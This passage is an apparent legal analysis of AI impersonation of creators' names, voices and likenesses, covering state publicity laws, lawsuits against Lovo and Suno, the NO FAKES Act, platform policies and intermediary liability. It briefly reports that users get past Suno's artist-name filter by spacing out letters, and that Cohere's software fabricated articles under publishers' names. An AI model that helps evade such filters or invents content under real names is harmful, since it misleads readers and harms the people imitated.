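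By that standard, "Jane Freidman" on a guide to publishing would probably identify Jane Friedman. But most of these decisions concern advertising, and they apply state laws, whose limits vary.

### Names in New York, California and Tennessee

New York has no judge-made right of publicity. Under sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, a living person can sue over the use of their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. The person need not be famous, so the law can help a first-time novelist who could not prove secondary meaning.

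New York courts have interpreted "name" rather strictly. A surname alone is usually not enough, and in 1968 a federal judge held that the statute did not protect the pen name "Dr. Seuss". The courts have been more willing to protect people against look-alikes. When Christian Dior used a Jacqueline Onassis look-alike in an advertisement, a New York judge reasoned that nobody can trade on another person's name or appearance and escape liability because the imitation is not identical. Friedman could use that reasoning against "Jane Freidman". Ted Gioia would have more trouble with "Frank Gioia", which shares only his surname.

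California has both a statute and a judge-made right. The statute, Civil Code section 3344, applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or to sell them. The judge-made right is broader because it protects a person's identity, however the defendant evokes it. In 1996 the Ninth Circuit let the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar sue General Motors for using his birth name, Lew Alcindor, in a commercial, although he had given up that name more than twenty years earlier.

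Tennessee updated its law for AI in 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The state already protected names, photographs and likenesses against unauthorized use in advertising and selling. The new act added voices, including simulated ones. It also made people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness when they know the person has not authorized it, and for supplying tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorized imitations. These newer rules cover only voice and likeness, so someone whose name alone has been imitated still has to rely on the older rule about advertising and selling. Roll Call notes that the act also protects record companies that have contracts with artists.

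All three states' laws protect bands poorly, because the right generally belongs to individual people and "King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard" isn't a person's name. Stu Mackenzie could complain that the King Lizard Wizard tracks credited him as composer, but that complaint would be about only his own name. The laws also don't cover most unauthorized biographies. In the 1960s Howard Hughes's company tried to use New York's statute against a biography of him and failed, so Kara Swisher would probably also fail against an accurate AI-written book about her.

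### Lehrman v. Lovo

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to buyers who turned out to be from Lovo, a text-to-speech company. They say the buyers told them the recordings were for academic research or test scripts. Lovo cloned both voices and offered them to its customers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". In July 2025 a federal judge in New York decided which of the actors' claims could continue.

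The actors' Lanham Act claims for false association, which is essentially false endorsement, and false advertising both failed. On the first, a celebrity's voice can work somewhat like a trademark, but the judge considered these actors' voices to be the service they sold, not a sign of who provided it.

The claim under New York's Civil Rights Law survived. Section 51 lists "voice", and the judge took the word to include a digital clone. The judge rejected Lovo's argument, based on a newer New York statute on digital replicas of dead performers, that living performers had no equivalent protection. The claim did not require either actor to be famous, or anyone to believe that Lehrman approved of what "Kyle Snow" was reading aloud.

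The actors could also go ahead with claims under the state's consumer protection laws over what Lovo had told its customers, and with a contract claim based on the buyers' messages about how they would use the recordings. Most of their copyright claims failed. The judge allowed one over Lovo's use of an actual recording, but the clones' output did not infringe the copyright in the recordings, because that copyright does not prevent others from imitating the sound. Several other state claims, including unfair competition, also failed.

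The judge assumed for this ruling that the actors' account was true, so Lovo may still win. But the ruling supports the argument for an identity right in the case of unknown performers. Trademark law did not help Lehrman and Sage because the public did not know them, but a 1903 privacy statute gave them a case. The ruling helps an imitated author less, because Lovo took the actors' voices, while the uploader in case B takes the author's name and not the voice.

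### The identity suits against Suno

Musicians are now trying similar laws against the music generator Suno. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, and two other musicians filed a class action in federal court in Massachusetts on August 31, 2026. Their claims do not depend on copyright infringement, according to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno For Violating Rights Of Publicity* (2026). They accuse Suno of storing "voiceprints", which are measurements of traits such as pitch and breath, and of treating an artist's name as a "retrieval key". Houghton (2026), in *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*, gives the complaint's main example, in which a prompt containing Isbell's name produced "Paper Bell", a country-flavored song with a vocal that the plaintiffs say imitates his.

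Suno responds that it does not let users prompt its model with artists' names. Its software turns a name into descriptive tags, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", according to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. According to the complaint, users get around this by putting spaces between the letters of a star's name, such as Taylor Swift's or Bad Bunny's. Uploaders use a similar trick on platforms.

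On November 3, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case. It compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" and claimed First Amendment protection for using a name as shorthand for a sound. It also argued that federal law overrides the state claims. Congress chose not to protect artistic style, Suno said, and letting musicians sue over it would create "a shadow state law IP regime".

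The musicians responded on November 24 with a new complaint that added sixteen plaintiffs, including the Chicks and the estates of the bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026) explains that Suno had objected that the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. The case now relies on publicity laws in fourteen states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois statute about biometric data. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the next day because of the new filing. Judges routinely do this when a new complaint replaces the one a motion challenged, so Suno can raise the same arguments again.

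The new complaint also covers Suno's latest model, v6, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians reply that a record company's license to use a recording does not include the performer's identity. They say the prompt "Willie Colón" still produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics.

The companies that control Elvis Presley's name and music sued Suno on November 6 in federal court in California. They combine copyright claims with one under the ELVIS Act and submitted nearly 50 recorded examples, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in datasets. Suno repeated that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names.

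If the musicians win, uploaders may find it harder to get a convincing imitation of Isbell's voice. They could still put a generic country vocal on a streaming service under the name "Jason Isbel".

### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The suits against Suno show why the industry wants a federal statute. Isbell's lawyers had to recruit plaintiffs state by state, and a right created by Congress could not conflict with federal law in the way Suno says state rights do. Members of Congress have put forward four versions of the NO FAKES Act since 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, and the latest, S. 4591, dates from May 20, 2026. The description below follows the text the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*.

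Every person, famous or not, would have the right to authorize the use of a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. People could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it during their lifetime. Their heirs would hold it for ten years after the death and could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, as long as they kept using the voice or likeness.

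The bill defines a digital replica as a new and highly realistic computer-made imitation that people can easily recognize as a particular person's voice or appearance. The imitation must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The definition covers cases where the person did not perform or appear, and cases where someone has materially changed the fundamental character of a real performance.

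The bill would impose liability for two kinds of conduct. The first is making an unauthorized replica available to the public, and the bill expressly includes companies that supply recordings to streaming services, as music distributors do. The second is offering a product made mainly to produce unauthorized replicas of specific people, or promoted for that purpose. A general music generator would probably not be covered, which may help explain why OpenAI could endorse the bill.

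A label reading "made with AI" would be no defense, which follows from the supporters' view that confusion is the wrong test. Confusion still matters for documentary and biographical works, which may use a replica of their subject unless this creates the false impression that the person took part. Other exceptions cover news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. The committee added protection for a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who has no public recognition or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value.

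A person who finds an unauthorized replica could send the platform a signed notice identifying it. The platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Services built on user uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints to block later uploads of the same file. A fingerprint matches one piece of material, so a newly generated song in the same voice would need another notice.

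The uploader could send a counter-notice, which Manatt calls the most significant change from earlier versions. It would need a notary-witnessed signature, contact details that go to the complainant, a statement under penalty of perjury, and consent to be sued in federal court. The platform could restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant had sued. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as doing so knowingly.

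The injured person could recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or these fixed amounts if they are higher:

| Who is liable | Fixed damages for each work containing a replica |
|---|---|
| An individual, such as an uploader | $5,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |
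| Any other company | $25,000 |

At $5,000 a track, an uploader with a hundred songs in a cloned voice would owe $500,000, even if no song had earned more than a few dollars. A court could add punitive damages for willful violations.

The bill would also let a name holder who has sent a notice ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering an online service to identify an anonymous uploader. The clerk would have to issue the subpoena if the papers were in order, so the name holder would not need to sue an unnamed defendant first.

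### Cases A and B under the bill

In case A, the songs under a shortened band name, the result depends entirely on the vocals. If they are realistic enough for listeners to identify the band's singer, each track is a digital replica, and the singer can demand its removal whatever the act calls itself. If the uploader used a generic voice, or the songs are instrumental, the bill does not apply. The definition doesn't cover style or names, so an uploader could avoid the bill by changing the voice and keeping the name "King Lizard Wizard".

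Even when a track uses a cloned voice, some of the bill's provisions may not work well for streaming services. Its notice rules cover a music service only to the extent that it offers a significant amount of material uploaded by ordinary users, and most of Spotify's catalog comes from distributors. If the rules did not cover Spotify, it would be liable only when it knew that a track was an unauthorized replica and did not remove it promptly. The subpoena might then also be unavailable against Spotify, because it applies only to online services as the bill defines them.

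The bill does even less in case B, an AI-generated book under an author's altered name. It covers only voices and faces, so the author of the real books would have no claim over the text or the byline. She would have a claim if the cover carried a realistic AI-made portrait of her, or if the uploader released an audiobook in her cloned voice. An ordinary photograph copied from her website would not count, since it is neither newly created nor computer-generated. Eric Topol, whose name and image appeared on dozens of books he had not written, would therefore have to show how the uploaders made each picture.

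A name holder in case B could still rely on state law. The bill would override state claims only over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness in expressive works, and it would spare claims that existed on January 2, 2025. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, gives the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive. "Jane Freidman" would still fall under New York's or California's law on names.

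### The dispute over free speech

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, but Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, said it raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech". Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and Eric Schmitt of Missouri also voiced concerns, as did Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, although he thought the latest draft was much improved.

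Civil liberties groups are more hostile to the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, urged the committee not to advance it. Its article *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress, and *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) calls it "another layer of internet censorship". The American Civil Liberties Union and FIRE, a free-expression group, have also objected on speech grounds. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, said the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content and burdens creators with an "unworkable" counter-notice system.

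The bill does create the incentive that Bos describes. A platform that wrongly removes a parody owes its maker nothing under the bill, while one that wrongly leaves a replica up may owe $25,000 or far more. The platform can also ignore a valid counter-notice. To file one, a satirist who posts anonymously would have to visit a notary and then give contact details to the person being mocked.

The sponsors reply that the bill is already a compromise. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office points to the exceptions based on the First Amendment and the new counter-notice procedure, which it says protects speech. Coons says everyone deserves control over their own likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". The text gives them some further support, since a service that reasonably believed that something was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, and a complainant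 who ignored the exception for parody would risk the $25,000 penalty.

These provisions do more to discourage careless complaints than to stop platforms from removing lawful material out of caution. A record company might hesitate to send a notice about an obvious joke, but a platform that receives one still has little reason to spend time judging the joke, and the parodist would have to sue to collect the penalty. Technology companies disagree about the bill, which YouTube and TikTok support.

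Blackburn tried to pass the bill in the full Senate on September 30. Cruz blocked it single-handedly, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), and he objected again on November 17. A spokesperson for Blackburn said in June that she was also negotiating with the White House over a larger AI package that would include the bill. In the House, the Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June. If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time.

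### Denmark's bill on imitations

Denmark may legislate sooner. In October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a bill to ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to make technology companies remove unlawful deepfakes quickly and that Stampe hopes it will take effect at the new year. Someone has turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her permission. The proposal still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

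The bill follows a broad political agreement from June 2025. It would allow satire, parody, and political or social criticism, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) adds that this would not cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Danish judges would therefore have to decide how dangerous a false impression was, which is a harder question than the American exception for parody raises. Like the American bill, the Danish one concerns how a person looks and sounds. It would probably not help a Danish novelist who found a generated book under a misspelling of her name, with no picture of her on the cover.

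## The view that platforms should prevent it

Trademark law, the cybersquatting rules and publicity law all leave enforcement to the name holder, who usually can't identify the uploader, and the uploader can publish another fake the next day. After finding the false books under her name in 2023, Friedman asked Amazon and its book-review site, Goodreads, for a way to verify authorship or to let authors block books wrongly credited to them. People who share her view think fakes have to be stopped at upload. A platform or distributor can refuse a fake, and the same uploader's next one, before the public sees it, while a court can't act until someone sues.

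The figures support this view. The distributor iMusician reports that Sony Music asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 AI-generated songs impersonating its artists, among them Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles. At five minutes a notice, that is more than five years' work for one employee, which a folk duo with day jobs can't pay for as Sony can. Platforms already remove material on a much larger scale. Spotify took down more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, according to Lee's *Spotify removes 75m spammy sludge AI tracks* (2025).

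### What Spotify, Amazon and YouTube do now

In September 2025 Spotify announced a stronger impersonation policy, a spam filter and AI disclosures in song credits, according to Moderelli's *Spotify Targets AI “Slop” and Embraces AI Music in New Policy* (2025). Music on the service may now imitate an artist's voice only with the artist's authorization. TipRanks, quoting the announcement, reports that Spotify was testing ways for distributors to stop uploaders from sending music to someone else's profile, and would let artists report such a "mismatch" before release. The spam filter flags uploaders and tracks without needing a complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify Embraces Creative AI While Cracking Down on Fraud* (2025).

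King Lizard Wizard still appeared on Spotify some weeks later. Its uploader had not sent any music to the band's own profile, so there was no mismatch to report. The general ban on impersonation covered this case, but Spotify enforced the ban only after fans complained.

In 2026 Spotify began testing a tool called Artist Profile Protection with a limited group of artists. According to Spotify's help page, artists who turn it on get a notice when someone delivers a release with their name attached, and they can remove their name before the release comes out or up to 28 days afterward. If they do nothing, the release goes live and lists them. Under the rule on an earlier version of the page, a release would carry the artist's name only if the artist approved it. Spotify now offers that stricter rule only as a test setting for some artists whose profiles attract frequent fakes. Those artists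 also get an "artist key", a code that trusted distributors can attach to genuine releases so that they go through without approval.

The tool might have caught Maiberg's experiment, in which an AI-generated song appeared on a real punk band's page, though some distributors' releases are not yet eligible for removal. It would have missed King Lizard Wizard, which listed a different name. The false credit to Stu Mackenzie as composer would not have triggered it either, because the tool checks composer credits only on classical releases. Protecting only the exact name also gives impersonators a reason to use a slightly different one.

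In September 2023, a month after Friedman's complaint, Amazon's self-publishing service limited each account to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly reported that publishers could ask for an exception, and Holloway, who writes for the Alliance of Independent Authors, says Amazon decides these requests case by case. According to the Authors Guild (2023), Amazon said at the time that it had not seen a spike in publishing. It presented the limit as a precaution against abuse. The limit slows someone who publishes in bulk but would not stop a single well-chosen fake.

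Amazon's rules for self-publishers also require them to tell the company when text, images or translations are AI-generated. Outside the United States, the rules ban summaries, study guides and other companion books unless the copyright holder has given written permission. Publishers don't need that permission in the United States, where uploaders sold most of the sham companions described earlier. The ban would not cover a new book under an altered byline, as in case B, in any country, because it isn't a companion to another book.

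For everything else Amazon relies on complaints. Its *Content Guidelines for Books* require authors and publishers to make sure that their books respect trademark and publicity rights, and Amazon investigates any book that someone reports. A publisher whose title Amazon removes can appeal. The guidelines cover altered names as well as exact ones, but they help a name holder only after she has found the book and persuaded Amazon that she has a right in the name. Friedman failed to persuade Amazon even though her case involved her exact name.

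YouTube has a tool that searches AI-generated videos for a person's face. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares it to Content ID, which matches uploads against copyrighted recordings. According to YouTube's help page, users submit a reference of their face and agree to biometric processing. The tool then shows them any matches. They can request removal, and YouTube decides under its privacy rules.

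YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to everyone in its program for paid creators in September 2025. One of its executives told Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that the tool would "scale" a protection already available through privacy complaints. YouTube later extended it to officials, journalists and celebrities, and then to all creators aged 18 and over. Android Authority points out that the tool does not yet detect cloned voices, although PPC Land found that YouTube planned to add audio in 2026. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* quotes the company as calling the number of removals "very small". That could mean that harmful fakes are rare, that enrolled people tolerate most of them, or that the software misses many.

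| Measure | What sets it off | Would it catch a near-miss name? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify's rule on voices | An unauthorized imitation of an artist's voice | Only if the vocals also copy the artist |
| Spotify's Artist Profile Protection | A release that lists the artist's own name | No |
| Spotify's spam filter | Signs of spamming by the uploader | Only if the uploader also spams |
| Amazon's daily limit | The number of new titles from one account | No |
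| Amazon's complaint route | A report about a particular book | Yes, if Amazon accepts the claim |
| YouTube's likeness detection | The face of an enrolled person | No |

### Liability for what users do

American law gives platforms some reason to act on complaints, because someone who helps another person infringe a trademark can be liable for contributory infringement. The Lanham Act does not mention this liability. Judges derived it from general tort law, as Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a company is liable if it intentionally induces someone to infringe, or if it keeps supplying a product or service to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

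The Court took both halves of the test from disputes over drinks and medicines. In a 1924 case, a salesman for the maker of Quin-Coco persuaded druggists to dispense it when a prescription called for Coco-Quinine, and the Court held the maker liable for the druggists' deception. In a 1946 case, Coca-Cola sued a rival cola maker because bars were serving the rival's drink to customers who had ordered a Coke. Coca-Cola lost, since a supplier does not have to stop selling merely because some of its customers might cheat.

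Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit Tiffany jewelry on the site, and in 2010 the Second Circuit held that eBay's general awareness of counterfeits was not enough to make it liable. Tiffany had to show that eBay knew of particular listings and failed to act, and eBay had promptly removed the listings that Tiffany reported. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit took the same view in a case against Redbubble, a marketplace that prints users' designs on clothes and other goods. But a platform can still be liable if it deliberately avoids learning about particular infringing listings.

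Other courts have expected more, mainly from flea markets and landlords. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld a verdict against the operators of a shopping mall. The eyewear company Luxottica had told them that some tenants, whom it did not name, might be selling counterfeits, and the court thought it was reasonable to expect the operators to take a quick look at 130 booths. Some trial courts have applied similar reasoning to online platforms.

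In case A, where the songs appeared under a shortened band name, Spotify would probably not be liable under the Tiffany rule until someone told it about the fake page. After a detailed notice, it would have to remove the page or risk liability. The rule therefore gives platforms good reason to handle complaints but little reason to search for fakes themselves.

The rule is also less useful against an uploader who starts again. In the Redbubble case, the Ninth Circuit limited the duty to specific infringements a platform knows or has reason to know about, so a second page called "King Gizard" would probably require a second notice. A band could argue that the *Inwood* test applies to the uploader rather than the page, so a distributor must stop serving an account it knows to be infringing. This argument fits the wording of the test well, and distributors, unlike the public, can see that both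 fakes came from one account.

A notice about a near-identical name also gives a platform weaker evidence of infringement than a notice about a counterfeit. Tiffany could tell eBay that it had not made a particular bracelet, which left eBay no difficult judgment to make. A band that complains about the name King Lizard Wizard is asking the platform to decide that listeners would probably be confused, a question judges answer by weighing eight factors. The more the altered name differs from the original, the more easily a platform can say that it received an accusation but never knew of an infringement.

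Self-published paperbacks may be different, because Amazon prints them. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, revived Ohio State University's claim that Redbubble had itself infringed the university's marks. The court distinguished Redbubble from sites that merely connect buyers and sellers, because Redbubble's business brings the infringing goods into existence. An author in case B could make the same argument about a paperback that Amazon prints and sells. If it succeeded, Amazon's lack of knowledge would be no defense. The argument would not apply to a song on Spotify, because a distributor supplies the finished recording.

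### Cox v. Sony

A Supreme Court decision about copyright may weaken the *Inwood* test. Sony and other record companies sued Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers shared music files illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, rejected the "knowledge plus material contribution" standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026).

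A company now commits contributory copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* lists two ways to prove that intent: the company actively induced the infringement, or it sold a service "tailored to infringement". Knowing about an infringer and doing nothing is not enough to make a company liable.

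Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) quotes her objection that the majority "dismantles the statutory incentive structure" of copyright law. Congress had offered online services protection from copyright suits if they removed infringing material and cut off repeat offenders. A service that can't be held liable has less use for that protection.

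Bernstein and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise, think the reasoning in *Cox* will probably apply to trademarks too. Judges created contributory liability for copyright and trademark infringement from the same general principles, and policing users is equally burdensome for platforms in both fields. In 1984 the Supreme Court said that trademark law had the narrower rule. After *Cox* it has the broader one, so plaintiffs will prefer trademark claims until courts align the two rules. In a later patent case, *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), the Court relied on *Cox* to require affirmative steps rather than passive ones.

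Courts have barely begun to consider the question. The one trademark ruling that Bernstein and colleagues cite is *Pepaj v. Barcode*, in which a federal court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a claim against an alleged infringer's landlord in July 2026. The judge said that the plaintiffs had not come close to meeting the *Cox* standard, but that the court did not need to decide whether it applied. Trial and appeals courts remain bound by *Inwood*, which the Supreme Court did not discuss in *Cox*. They could still read *Inwood* narrowly, for example by requiring actual knowledge instead of "reason to know."

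If courts did adopt the *Cox* rule for trademarks, a band's notice would lose most of its legal force, because Spotify clearly has many legitimate uses and ignoring a complaint does not amount to encouraging the uploader. Bernstein and colleagues mention a more cautious reading, on which knowing of a specific infringer and doing nothing could sometimes still amount to inducement. They advise trademark owners to register their marks, send notices that identify each infringing item, and follow up if the platform does not respond. A record of these steps would help under either rule.

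### Section 230 and the split over publicity rights

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services another defense against many claims. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post. If the imitated author sued Amazon for defamation over a fake book that an uploader wrote, Section 230 would probably end the case.

The law makes an exception for intellectual property. Trademark claims, including section 43(a) claims over an unregistered name, can therefore go ahead, subject to the limits on contributory infringement. The exception does not cover every Lanham Act claim. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that a false advertising claim, which needs no trademark, was not an intellectual property claim.

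Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims under state publicity rights. An author with an altered byline might most want to rely on these rights. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit read the law's exception for "intellectual property" to cover only federal intellectual property, partly because services would otherwise have to follow the varying laws of fifty states. In that circuit, which includes California, Section 230 therefore blocks a publicity claim against a platform over a user's post.

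The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television news anchor in Philadelphia, discovered that advertisers were using a photo of her from a convenience store's security camera without her consent. One advertisement, for a dating service, appeared on Facebook. Two of the three judges held that a state right of publicity is intellectual property and that the exception is not limited to federal law, so Hepp could sue Facebook.

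Friedman might have trouble even in a court that agreed with *Hepp*. In 2023 a federal trial judge in New York held that claims under the state's Civil Rights Law fall outside the exception because that law is a privacy statute. The judge dismissed a model's claims against Amazon and other retailers over pictures on their sites. On that reasoning, ordinary people can use New York's strong protection for their names against the uploader but not against the platform.

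### When the platform recommends the fake

Spotify hosted King Lizard Wizard and also recommended it through Release Radar. Courts also differ on whether a platform loses its Section 230 protection when it recommends content. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. That suit concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her videos of a choking "challenge". The Second Circuit had protected Facebook's recommendations in 2019. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds.

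Section 230 does not bar a trademark claim, but the band would still have to show that recommending the track was itself infringement or made Spotify liable for the uploader's infringement. *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009) gives the band some support. The Second Circuit held there that Google used a computer repair company's trademark in commerce when it recommended and sold the name to advertisers as a search term. Spotify likewise shows an act's name in a playlist that it compiles to attract and keep subscribers. But Google chose the name it recommended and sold, whereas Release Radar only displayed the name that the uploader supplied.

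In the eBay case, however, the Second Circuit refused to hold eBay liable for its sellers' counterfeits, even though eBay had advertised the Tiffany jewelry on its site and bought search advertising for it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a terrorism case, the Supreme Court held that recommendation software that treats all content alike did not make its owners accomplices. A court would probably treat Release Radar the same way if nobody at Spotify knew about the fake. The band would have a much better case if Spotify kept recommending the track after a clear notice, and under a *Cox* standard the band might need to show that sort of affirmative act.

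### Duties in the European Union and the INFORM Consumers Act

European law gives name holders a more formal complaint procedure. As in the United States, the marketplace itself usually isn't infringing. The EU's highest court held in 2011 that when sellers on eBay include a trademark in their listings, the sellers, not eBay, are using it. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out what a service must do about its users' illegal material, including trademark infringements.

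Every hosting service must offer an easy electronic way to report such material, and must tell the person who complained what it decided. A service can lose its protection from liability after receiving a precise notice, but only if a diligent service could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". That condition seriously weakens the rule against near-miss names. An exact copy of a registered name on the same kind of product might satisfy it, but a service could dispute whether a name like King Lizard Wizard does.

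National regulators can name expert organizations as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first. An individual author can't become one, but a writers' or musicians' association could apply and send notices for members who lack Sony's resources. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and stop processing complaints from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones.

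Under the EU's Digital Services Act, someone who disagrees with a platform's decision can take it to a certified dispute body outside the courts, and the platform normally pays the fees. This is the closest existing equivalent to the domain name panels, but the body's decision does not bind the platform. The Act also forbids member states to require general monitoring, so a regulator could not order a music service to check every upload for suspicious names. But a regulator can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for neglecting its duties under the Act.

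Marketplaces must also identify their sellers. Before a trader can sell to EU consumers through a marketplace, the platform must collect the trader's name, address, contact details, payment account and proof of identity, and make an effort to check them. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force in the United States since June 2023, is similar but covers only sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over twelve months. The marketplace must verify these sellers' bank, tax and contact details, and sellers with annual revenue of $20,000 or more must generally disclose their name and address to buyers.

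Checks like these would help a name holder find out whom to sue, but they were designed for people who sell goods through a site. The INFORM Act covers only new, tangible consumer products, so it does not reach songs or e-books. Paperbacks are tangible, but Amazon normally sells self-published ones itself, which makes the uploader its supplier rather than a marketplace seller. Most fakes would also fall short of the Act's threshold. The European duty applies only where the trader contracts with the consumer through the platform, and a Spotify subscriber's contract is with Spotify.

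### Makers of AI tools

The company whose software generated a fake may also seem a natural company to sue. Two rulings in November 2025 dealt with trademarks in AI output.

Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London, partly because the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes put blurred Getty Images or iStock watermarks on its pictures. Stability argued that it merely supplied a tool and that its users controlled the output. The judge disagreed, because Stability was responsible for the training data that led the model to produce watermarks, and no user wanted them. She therefore held that Stability itself was using the marks, unlike eBay and Google in the earlier European cases.

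In Getty's case against Stability, one disputed mark was a watermark on a picture of a Japanese temple garden that seemed to read "imaiges", with an extra "i". The judge held that the mark was not identical to Getty's, because an average consumer would notice the difference, but that it was close enough to cause confusion. Some users might think that Getty had licensed its pictures to Stability. The judge found the marks identical for certain iStock watermarks.

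Getty's victory was small. It lost on the later versions of the model because it had no evidence that anyone in Britain had produced a watermark with them outside Getty's own tests. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge took care not to generalize beyond the proven instances. In December 2025 the same judge refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings, saying that its main grounds had no real prospect of success (Smith 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Getty received permission to appeal on whether the model is an "infringing copy" of its pictures under copyright law (Popple and Acton 2026). Hogan Lovells reports that the judge had ruled that it was not, because the model does not store the pictures.

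The American case is *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, the publishers' suit mentioned earlier. When Cohere's software could not look up a requested article on the web, it sometimes made one up and presented it under the publication's name. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025), the judge called this "a classic passing-off claim". Cohere said it had used the names only to identify what the user had asked for. The publishers replied that by that logic anyone could put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel had not made, and the judge agreed.

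The judge also read the Supreme Court's *Dastar* decision in a way that would help the author in case B. On this reading, *Dastar* bars a trademark claim against a defendant who presents the plaintiff's content as their own, but not against one who puts the plaintiff's name on content the plaintiff did not write, as an uploader with a fake byline does.

In the same ruling, McMahon saw no need to apply the *Polaroid* factors because Cohere had displayed the publishers' exact marks, but a court would have to apply them if the software had altered the plaintiff's name. The publishers' contributory copyright claim also survived, but on the "know or have reason to know" standard that the Supreme Court rejected for copyright four months later in *Cox*. That decision does not affect the trademark claims, which accuse Cohere of using the marks itself. A similar suit by Britannica and Merriam-Webster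 against OpenAI adds a claim for diluting their famous marks, according to Reed Smith.

Neither ruling would do much about the uploaders in cases A and B. Stable Diffusion and Cohere's software added the names to their output, but an impersonator usually gets a nameless song from the generator and types a name such as "King Lizard Wizard" into a distributor's form. The London judge thought a user's view of who was responsible might depend on whether the user had deliberately sought the result. The reasoning would fit better if an image generator, asked for the cover of a jazz guide, added "by Ted Goia" unprompted.

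### The platforms' reply

Platforms answer that they can't do what their critics want without harming honest users. Their strongest argument is that even an accurate filter flags mostly honest uploads when fakes are rare. Suppose a music service receives 100,000 new tracks a day, 50 of them under near-identical names, and its software catches all 50 but also flags one honest track in a hundred. Its staff would get about 1,050 alerts a day, and only one in 21 would be a fake. The service could compare new names only with those that many people search for. That would reduce false alarms but leave out little-known musicians, who most need the help.

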